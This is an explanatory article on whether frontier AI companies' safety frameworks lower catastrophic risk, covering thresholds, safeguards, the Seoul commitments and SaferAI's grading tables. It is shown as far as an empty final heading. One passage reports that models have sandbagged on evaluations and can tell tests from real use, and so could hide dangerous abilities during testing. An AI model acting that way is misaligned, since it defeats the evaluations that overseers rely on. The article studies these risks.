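# Whether frontier AI safety frameworks reduce risk

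## What a frontier AI safety framework is and which companies have one

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI company explains how it will test its most capable models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds them. "Frontier" refers to general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Most frameworks cover rare and severe harms, such as an epidemic started with a model's help, and leave everyday faults, such as wrong or offensive answers, to other company policies. Companies began writing them voluntarily in 2023. Lawmakers have since built on them, and a California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

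Companies present frameworks as a way to keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low. Judging whether the frameworks succeed requires knowing what each company has committed to do, and these commitments vary considerably.

### What a framework contains

Most companies start from a short list of dangers. METR, the research non-profit that proposed the idea of these frameworks, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The three dangers that recur most often are help with making biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Automated research is on the list because a model that did the work of AI researchers could speed up progress so much that the other dangers would also develop very quickly. Some companies add loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and the developer cannot stop it. Naver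 and xAI use that term, while Google DeepMind writes of "misalignment". A few lists are quite different. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and NVIDIA's includes unlawful discrimination on a large scale.

For each danger, a company then usually sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it must take stronger measures. Nine of the twelve do this, all except Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. OpenAI has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) enough help to create a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. Microsoft also grades models by the person's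 skill and the weapon's novelty, on a scale from low to critical. In its 2025 text, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, a narrower test than whether it would make one easier.

Companies also use different baselines to measure how much help a model gives. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best models of 2023. A given model appears to add less when the baseline is later, so two companies could agree on every test result for the same model and still disagree on whether it had reached a threshold. Most thresholds are also described in words, and only xAI and Magic rely heavily on benchmark scores.

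When a model crosses a threshold, the frameworks call for safeguards. All twelve companies describe measures to control what users can get out of a model, such as training it to refuse, filtering questions and answers, or limiting who has access. All except Naver also describe measures to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any filters. Nine companies also state conditions for holding back a release, and eight state conditions for halting development.

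### One commitment, from test to safeguard

An if-then commitment is a company's promise to take a specific measure if a model reaches a specific threshold. Anthropic's commitment on biological weapons, as it stood in 2025, is a good example to follow from start to finish because the company had described the measure before it needed it.

The condition was that a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic's staff gathered indirect evidence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, they assessed how much it helped novices, how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. They then had to infer from those results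 whether a real novice could make or obtain a weapon with the model's help.

According to *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an interim edition of the government-backed *International AI Safety Report*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help someone create biological weapons. None of the companies had to show that a model would definitely provide such help.

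The measure followed from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which set out graded "AI Safety Level" standards. A model at this threshold had to meet the third level, both for deployment and for security. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it keeps the policy's history, still carries its outline of October 2024, which it called non-binding. The deployment side has four layers:

- access controls that adjust the safeguards to the customer;
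- classifiers, which are AI models that check each question and answer as it passes and can trigger a block;
- slower monitoring that examines the model's answers in more depth afterwards;
- a rapid-response procedure for patching newly found jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get round a model's refusals.

For security, Anthropic planned to require more than one person's authorisation for access to the weights and to hire outside experts to attempt break-ins. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate measures in place. Anthropic gave up the unconditional form of that promise in 2026.

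Higher tiers can require safeguards earlier in a model's life. OpenAI requires robust safeguards before release for a model at High, and during development for a model at Critical, whatever the plans for release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model, citing internal evaluations from the preceding days and expert assessments. If Astra was at that level, OpenAI already needed safeguards for its own work on the model.

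Companies assess themselves under these frameworks. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development or deployment goes ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects members of the board. The policy requires explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models (accounts of how harm could come about) from which the company derives its thresholds.

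### From the first frameworks to the Seoul commitments

METR introduced the concept of a frontier AI safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September of that year, and OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). Google DeepMind dates the first version of its framework to 17 May 2024.

Four days later, on the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to write such documents. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Amazon, Microsoft, Zhipu AI in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. The commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary but fairly specific. Each company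 agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, to explain how it would keep risks below them, and to continue developing or deploying a model only if it judged that the risk left after safeguards would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could define thresholds by capability, estimated risk or other factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them.

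The companies also agreed to a deadline of the next summit, held in France in February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that four more companies signed shortly before the summit: NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. An entry on METR's website dated 8 February 2025 already lists eight companies with published policies, including five newcomers: Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

### Counting to twelve

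By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve frameworks, and the median score was about 18 per cent.

The figure of twelve companies is used in two different senses. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled during the year, to at least twelve. Three months later, in the full report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that twelve companies "published or updated" frameworks in 2025.

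The November wording fits the record better. If the total more than doubled to twelve in 2025, at most five frameworks existed when the year began. Those five are Anthropic's, OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's, Magic's and Naver's, which are also the first five entries in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's index of the documents. The other seven, from Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and xAI, were therefore new in 2025. xAI also revised its framework later that year.

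Three of the five older frameworks changed in 2025. Anthropic issued version 2.1 in March and version 2.2 in May, OpenAI issued its second version in April, and Google DeepMind issued version 2.0 in February and version 3.0 in September. METR's index shows no revision for Magic or Naver. On that evidence, ten companies published or updated a framework in 2025, and twelve had one in total.

All twelve signed the Seoul commitments. The other eight of the twenty signatories did not deliver what they had committed to. As of December 2025, METR listed six of them as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but included no plan for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two prominent Chinese developers,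 did not sign the commitments.

### Four frameworks compared

In July 2026, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published and updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July. OpenAI kept its 2025 framework as the foundation. In May, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had added a second document to show how its practices line up with the new laws. The second document has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the 2025 framework.

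*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, describes how the company changed its framework. Google DeepMind added "tracked" capability levels to its existing "critical" ones, merged its categories for misalignment and machine-learning research, and adopted a stricter security standard for misuse risks to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

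| Framework and version | Risks with thresholds | Tiers | What the top tier requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Four thresholds, each with its own measures | For automated research: ambitious security projects, logging of all critical development work, alignment assessments, external review of risk reports |
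| OpenAI, version 2, 15 April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development, even if no release is planned |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; harmful manipulation; misalignment and machine-learning research | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Mitigation of the severe risk, following a plan prepared in advance |
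| Amazon, 2025 text, no revision listed by December 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; automated AI research | One Critical Capability Threshold for each risk | "Appropriate safeguards" |

The clearest difference between the columns is on cyberattacks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon all have a threshold for them. Anthropic's current table has none, although METR counted cyber operations among the risks that the 2025 version covered. A finding like the one OpenAI announced about Astra would not by itself meet any threshold in Anthropic's table.

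Anthropic's document gives two sets of measures for each threshold. The company plans to take the first set whatever its competitors do, and it recommends the second, more demanding set for the whole industry. The table above shows only the first set. For the most dangerous capabilities, the recommendations include security at roughly the fourth level of a scale by RAND, an American research institute. That level is meant to withstand even well-resourced attackers. Anthropic states that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to the recommended set.

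Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusually exact. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a baseline year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, a ninefold gain overall. At twice that rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The company must also judge how much of the gain came from automation and how much from hiring more people or buying more computers.

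## How a framework could lower risk, step by step

A framework reduces risk if the expected harm is lower with it than it would have been without it. This compares a company that has the framework with the same company without it, facing the same competitors, customers and technology.

### Risk, and risk compared with what

Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the two, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar definition from an international guide to safety standards. A disaster that has a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year and would kill 10,000 people has an expected harm of 100 deaths a year. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets its threshold for a catastrophic outcome at 10,000 deaths, though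 it acknowledges that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

Many organisations define risk more broadly. ISO 31000, a general standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including opportunities as well as losses. A company can reduce risk in this sense by insuring itself against lawsuits, but that does not protect the people its model might hurt. Ziosi and colleagues do not count such transfers of risk as mitigation because the transfers do not themselves reduce harm.

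The counterfactual is what would have happened without the framework, which differs from the situation before it was adopted. Models keep gaining abilities, so the total danger could rise in a year when a framework prevented a good deal of harm. A company without a framework may also take precautions, because it still has customers, a reputation and possible lawsuits to think about. It might well train its models to refuse dangerous requests, for example. Only the precautions that the framework adds count in its favour.

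Some companies measure marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds compared with a world without that model. This is a different counterfactual, so it cannot show what a framework achieves. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* also warns that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure risk relative to their competitors. For example, five companies could each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, and each could truthfully call its own contribution small while the total risk kept growing.

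### The chain from document to prevented harm

A framework can prevent harm directly only if five things happen in order:

1. The company commits itself to test for a dangerous ability and to take a stated measure if it finds one.
2. Its tests detect the ability in a model that has it.
3. The company applies the safeguard, even if doing so is expensive or delays a release.
4. The safeguard works, meaning that it stops an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded.
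5. The harm does not move elsewhere.

Detection here means a result strong enough to trigger the safeguard, so the companies that strengthened their protections in 2025 because they could not rule out a dangerous ability count as having detected one. The last step concerns displacement, since someone blocked by one company's filters may get the same help from another company's model, or from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the filters.

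Once the commitment exists, the proportional reduction in risk is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeeded:

reduction = P(tests detect) × P(company applies, given detection) × P(safeguard works, given application) × P(no displacement, given that it works)

Suppose, for illustration, that the tests detect the ability 70 per cent of the time, the company then applies the safeguard 90 per cent of the time, the safeguard stops 80 per cent of the attempts that would have succeeded, and half of the people it stops find no other route. The risk would fall by about a quarter (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 0.25). A yearly risk of 1 per cent would fall to about 0.75 per cent, and 100 expected deaths a year to about 75.

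The table changes one or more of these invented numbers at a time.

| Case | Detect | Apply | Work | No displacement | Reduction | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.75% |
| Tests nearly always miss the ability | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2% | 0.98% |
| Harm nearly always moves elsewhere | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 3% | 0.97% |
| Safeguard almost unbeatable | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 31% | 0.69% |
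| Everything perfect except displacement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.50% |

The reduction can never exceed the smallest of the four probabilities, so if any one of them is close to zero, the reduction is too, however good the rest of the company's work. For example, if half of the people a company stops go elsewhere, it cannot cut the risk by more than half, even if its safeguards stop nearly every attempt.

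The example also assumes that the company would have done none of this without a framework. Suppose it would have tested less thoroughly, with a detection rate of 0.5, and acted on the results less often, at a rate of 0.6. Its safeguards would still have cut the risk by 12 per cent (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5), to 0.88 per cent. The framework then accounts only for the drop from 0.88 to 0.75 per cent, a reduction of about 15 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in the simpler calculation.

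Some supporters expected a much larger reduction. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a very good policy, implemented effectively, could cut risk perhaps tenfold. He expected stronger signs of dangerous abilities to appear before anything catastrophic happened, and he thought realistic requirements would lead developers either to manage the danger or to pause. A tenfold cut is a reduction of 0.9, so the four probabilities would have to average about 0.97. Christiano was describing an ideal policy, and he worried mainly about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out. A reader called the estimate "wild" because much depends on how hard the underlying problem turns out to be. If nobody knows how to build an adequate safeguard, the probability that it works is low whatever the framework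 requires, and the remaining protection is to hold the model back.

### When the steps affect each other

The formula is exact if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. In practice, researchers would probably have to estimate the four numbers separately, from different models and companies, and then multiply them. That is valid only if the steps are independent, which is doubtful for several reasons.

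The best documented reason is that an expensive safeguard can discourage detection. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued in 2026 that its old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly measures or even a pause. Suppose the company in the starting example adopts a stricter safeguard that works 95 per cent of the time instead of 80. If its staff then become more reluctant to read test results as alarming, and the probability of detection drops from 0.7 to 0.5, the total reduction in risk falls from 25 to 21 per cent despite the better safeguard.

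Attackers also differ in ability. A filter that blocks 95 of every 100 dangerous requests prevents 95 per cent of the harm only if all the requests are equally likely to lead to harm. If the five that get through come from the few people able to use the answers, the filter prevents very little harm. Those people may also be the best at finding another model, so the average rate of displacement may be too low for them.

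A model's behaviour can weaken two steps. Bengio and colleagues report experiments in which models did worse on evaluations than in other settings, a pattern called sandbagging, and note that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Such a model could hide a dangerous ability during the capability tests and then behave well while staff checked the safeguards.

Dependence between the steps can also make the true figure higher than the product of the averages. If a careful company has a 0.9 chance of success at both detecting and applying, and a careless company has a 0.3 chance at both, multiplying the averages gives 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The real average across the two companies is 0.45, because the company that is better at one step is also better at the other.

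### Four kinds of evidence

Evidence about frameworks can concern the text itself, whether the company followed it, whether the safeguards work, or whether harm fell. Alaga and colleagues make part of this distinction in their proposed grading scheme. It gives separate grades, from A to F, for whether a framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it, whether the company will follow it, and whether outsiders can check either point.

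A framework's text is the easiest thing to score. SaferAI acknowledges the limits of such scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. A company may do more than it publishes, or publish promises it does not keep, and an outsider cannot tell which without independent audits. SaferAI also scored whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was good, so a company could gain marks for a capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model before release. SaferAI suggests that better frameworks could make the industry substantially safer, but states that this assumes a framework's quality correlates with the reduction in risk. The assumption is reasonable, but scoring the text cannot test it.

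Proof that a company followed its framework would show that it ran the tests and applied the safeguards, but not that the tests could detect the ability they were meant to find or that the safeguards could withstand a determined user. A new jailbreak can get past a company's filters even if it installed every one it promised.

Good performance under test conditions may not carry over to real use. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers gave language models extra training to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The study shows how a standard test can miss a serious fault, though it did not examine safeguards against weapons.

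Even a safeguard that works in real use may leave total harm unchanged, because the people it stops may find help elsewhere or may never have been capable of an attack. The absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence that a framework works, since a disaster with a 1 per cent yearly chance will probably not happen in a given decade even without one.

Alaga and colleagues want a clear causal pathway from a framework to lower risk, backed by controlled experiments or relevant case studies. They rank expert agreement below this evidence because experts may share a bias. They concede that the scientific evidence will often not exist yet.

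### The official verdict: "uncertain"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.), the broadest review of the evidence, concludes that the effectiveness of frameworks "is uncertain" (section 3.2). It was written with guidance from more than 100 experts and published in February 2026, before the later framework revisions by Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

According to Bengio and colleagues, outsiders have done little to assess compliance because most frameworks are recent, little information is public, and no standardised external audits exist. The wider verdict also rests on doubts about the frameworks themselves. Other researchers have questioned how clear they are and how robust their thresholds are. Most frameworks lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, and they do not fully match international standards for risk management. Bengio and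 colleagues add that a framework's practical effect depends on how well and how fully the company carries it out.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the interim edition of November 2025, also notes that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's abilities to their possible effects in the world. Without that connection, a company can find that a model has crossed a threshold and still have no estimate of how much expected harm has changed.

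At the end of section 3.2, Bengio and colleagues list what remains unknown, and the gaps affect nearly every part of the calculation. Researchers lack evidence on how to measure the severity, prevalence and timing of emerging risks, so the example's starting figure of 1 per cent is a guess. They also do not know how far safeguards reduce those risks in real conditions, how fully companies meet their voluntary commitments, what obstacles get in the way, or how companies fit the frameworks into the rest of their risk management. It is also unclear how to encourage or enforce safeguards across many developers, which matters for displacement because harm moves most easily to a developer without them. Bengio and colleagues call for more access to data on how people use models after release, and consider it too early to judge in detail how the new laws will affect risk.

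This evidence is uncertain. A lack of outside checks doesn't show that the frameworks fail, and a company can't use it to claim that its framework works.

### Effects outside the chain

A framework can also change risk without stopping any particular attack, and Anthropic built its policy partly around such effects. Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, recalls the original goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One was to create a "forcing function", a rule that gives a company an urgent reason to develop protections. If, under the policy, a model is considered unsafe to train without certain protections, staff have to develop them before training it.

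In February 2026, Anthropic published its own assessment of how its policy had worked. It said the policy had pushed it to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous biological and chemical content, and had shown that the third-level safeguards were feasible at a reasonable cost. It also claimed that the policy had influence outside the company. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks, some companies installed similar classifiers, and the policy's principles helped inform laws in California and New York and the European Union's code of practice.

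These claims are plausible, but they come from the company whose policy is in question, and only Anthropic's staff can say what they would have built without it. The spread of frameworks is documented, but its cause is harder to establish because Karnofsky and METR were promoting the idea to developers at the time. If frameworks did spread good practice, that would also help within the chain, because fewer unprotected models would mean less displacement.

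Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. It acknowledged that this had failed, because its models approached thresholds without clearly passing them and its own uncertainty weakened its public case.

Frameworks can also increase risk. Alaga and colleagues warn that a framework with little evidence behind it may create "a false sense of security", so that people rely on it more than they should. They also describe "safety washing", in which a company overstates how good its framework is. Suppose a government puts off a law that would have cut the 1 per cent risk by 30 per cent, because it trusts a framework that cuts the risk by only 25 per cent. The risk is then 0.75 per cent instead of 0.70, so the framework has increased it even though every step in its chain worked as planned.

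Anthropic's 2026 revision made this argument concrete. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a commentary on the change, asks how much the company benefited from people who had acted on promises it later dropped. In comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the online forum LessWrong, one critic recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. Another commenter wrote that people had made career decisions because of it. The critics' main objection was that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes.

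One of the critics also argued that frameworks had drawn effort away from regulation. Around 2023, people worried about AI had to choose between asking governments to slow development directly, for instance by limiting computing power, and building evaluations and conditional commitments. The critic claimed that most of the field's resources had gone to evaluations and commitments. When another participant objected that this was too high, the critic estimated the share at around 60 per cent of talent and funding.

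Karnofsky replied that his writing had always presented conditional commitments as a route to regulation, and had discussed clauses that would release a company if less careful rivals caught up. He accepted that the complaints about broken promises were probably partly true, but he had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. According to another reply, governments had shown almost no interest in slowing AI immediately, which would mean that frameworks had displaced little. One defender acknowledged that the theory behind the policies had depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which now looked extremely unlikely. Another conceded that the critic's view of the policies had aged better than his own.

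The laws that followed do not fully support either camp. Frameworks did not prevent legislation altogether, and California's law adopted the idea of a published framework. But requiring a company to publish and follow its own plan is a much weaker measure than the limits the critics wanted. The testimony on whether governments would have imposed those limits without frameworks comes mostly, on both sides, from people who had already chosen a strategy. The warning about false assurance has stronger support, because Anthropic did withdraw a promise that some people say they had relied on, though nobody in the exchange measured how much their reliance changed the risk.

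## What the documents promise, and what grading them shows

The first step from document to prevented harm is a written commitment, which outsiders can read. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, has examined these commitments in the most detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, its researchers checked all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier paper, partly by the same people, that adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. They call the criteria an aspirational benchmark and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

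### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total. Risk identification covers which dangers a company considers, whether it looks for unknown ones, and whether it works out how harm could occur. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and the thresholds that follow. Risk treatment covers safeguards and how the company monitors them. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

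SaferAI graded twelve companies on 65 criteria, giving each of the 780 pairs one of seven marks: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A company gets 0 if it does not mention the practice, 25 if it addresses it partially with little detail, and 50 if its approach is structured but has important gaps. One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed every score for consistency across companies, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. SaferAI published its reasoning for every pair, with quotations, in more than 100,000 words.

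SaferAI graded only the text of the frameworks. In its first ratings, in October 2024, it had also given credit for other public documents, such as research papers, but it decided that this could favour companies that publish a lot.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
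| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

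The median score among the twelve frameworks is 18 per cent. A company that copied the best of their provisions for each criterion would score 54 per cent, which SaferAI takes as a sign that much stronger commitments are already feasible. This "peer ceiling" is highest for governance, at 75 per cent, because companies can borrow risk committees and audits from older industries. It is lowest for analysis and evaluation, at 39 per cent, where the necessary methods may not exist yet.

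The ceiling is probably a little too high. It uses the best of twelve marks on every criterion, so it also includes the graders' most generous judgements, and no company has shown that it could keep all these promises at once. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers the leaders in capability. SaferAI suggests that companies outside this group may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

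### One score from start to finish

xAI's score for risk tolerance shows how a few sentences become a percentage. Risk tolerance is the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. SaferAI gives an example of a good one: less than a 1 per cent chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

In its August 2025 framework, xAI wrote that it focuses on requests to its models that pose a "foreseeable and non-trivial risk" of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorist attacks on critical infrastructure. SaferAI asked three questions about this:

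- Does the company describe a tolerance, at least in words, for every risk? xAI received 50 per cent, because it gave figures for misuse but nothing for loss of control.
- Does it attach a probability to each outcome? xAI received 0, because "non-trivial" is not a probability.
- Does it express the tolerance as severity multiplied by probability? xAI again received 0.

The average is 17 per cent. Two more questions cover whether the company consulted the public or regulators when choosing its tolerance, and whether it justified any departure from the norms of other industries. xAI scored 0 on both. The first group of questions counts for 80 per cent of the risk tolerance score and these two for 20, so xAI's score is 13 per cent (0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 0). Risk tolerance makes up 35 per cent of the analysis and evaluation dimension. Thresholds, on which xAI scored 25, make up the other 65 per cent,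 so the score for the dimension is 21 per cent (0.35 × 13 + 0.65 × 25). Averaging that with 22, 5 and 16 for the other dimensions gives xAI's total of 16.

If xAI had stated an acceptable yearly probability for each of its risks and earned full marks on the second and third questions, its total would have risen to about 21 per cent, level with Meta's. But the 50 per cent on the first question may be generous, because xAI's sentence describes the requests it concentrates on blocking, not how much risk the company would accept after blocking them.

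### Where the promises are thinnest

All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on risk tolerance. Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent, because it lists the outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. No company states how likely such an outcome would have to be before it considered the risk unacceptable. Google DeepMind declined to set acceptance criteria for misalignment, saying that its thresholds for that risk were exploratory. A company that has not said how much residual risk it accepts cannot show that its safeguards are sufficient, and SaferAI found no company that had shown this in advance.

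Companies also promise very little about dangers they have not yet listed. Nine of the twelve scored 0 on looking for unknown risks before release, and the other three, Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA, scored at most 10 per cent. Meta does better after release, with periodic exercises to find new threats and a commitment to design tests for them. OpenAI's 2023 framework included a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk, but the company dropped the workstream in 2025.

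The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 30 per cent, because it listed conditions that would make a misaligned model safe enough, such as consistently applying human values in new situations, but it did not say how it would measure them. Google DeepMind wrote that it was still researching the problem. This gap is harder to close than the others because nobody yet knows which measures would work.

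Companies do not have that excuse for lacking internal audit. Seven scored 0 for an internal audit function involved in AI, and Microsoft scored highest, with 50 per cent, for placing its framework under its ordinary audit procedures. Eight companies scored 0 for an executive risk officer. All twelve scored 0 on a promise not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, although it requires no scientific advance and very little money. Companies did best at describing how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, with ten scoring 50 per cent or more.

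### When "will" becomes "may"

Many commitments leave the company free to do otherwise. xAI says it "may" temporarily shut down a system that poses unjustifiable risks. G42 says it will seek outside advice on its assessments as it deems appropriate. OpenAI lists safeguards for models at its High threshold but describes them as examples of what it might use. Its leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept residual risk. Other commitments postpone the details. In its 2025 framework, for example, Anthropic committed to developing plans for auditing its security but did not say what the audits would involve.

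SaferAI gives lower marks for this kind of language because it limits what outsiders can check. A company that writes that it "may notify" law enforcement keeps its word whether or not it ever does, so nobody can measure its compliance, even with full access to the company. California's law adds a reason to write this way, because large developers can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks.

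xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while SaferAI was working on the study, so its researchers could compare the versions. xAI's changed between February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind's between versions 2.0 and 3.0. The table gives the clearest changes. A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, and a safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe.

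| Company and subject | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, outside testing | External red teams would test the safeguards | xAI "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI, law enforcement | Would notify "immediately" | "May notify" |
| Google DeepMind, safety cases | "Will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | "May be updated if deemed necessary" |
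| Google DeepMind, monitoring after release | Named the evidence to use, such as records of misuse and continued testing | "Post-market monitoring" |
| Google DeepMind, automated research | Acceleration to, for example, twice the 2020–2024 rate | Acceleration "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind, cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind, oversight | Named three internal councils | "Appropriate governance function" |

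xAI's draft had also contained specific capability thresholds, which the company removed from the final text in August. Grok 4, the model it had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. This last finding comes from AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of AI companies run by Zach Stein-Perlman, which SaferAI cites.

SaferAI cautions that practice may not have changed along with the wording. A company could strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or could discover that its original commitment was badly designed. Neither company explained its changes well enough for outsiders to tell whether this had happened, whereas Anthropic explained its version 3 at length. Google DeepMind's revised framework is less exact, but it now also covers manipulation and misalignment.

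The practical effect of vaguer wording is clearest in the threshold for automated research. Under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, an outsider with the right data could have argued that AI progress had doubled in speed and that the company therefore had to adopt stronger measures. Under version 3.0, the outsider and the company would first have to agree on which historical rate to use and how much acceleration counts as substantial.

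### A second set of grades

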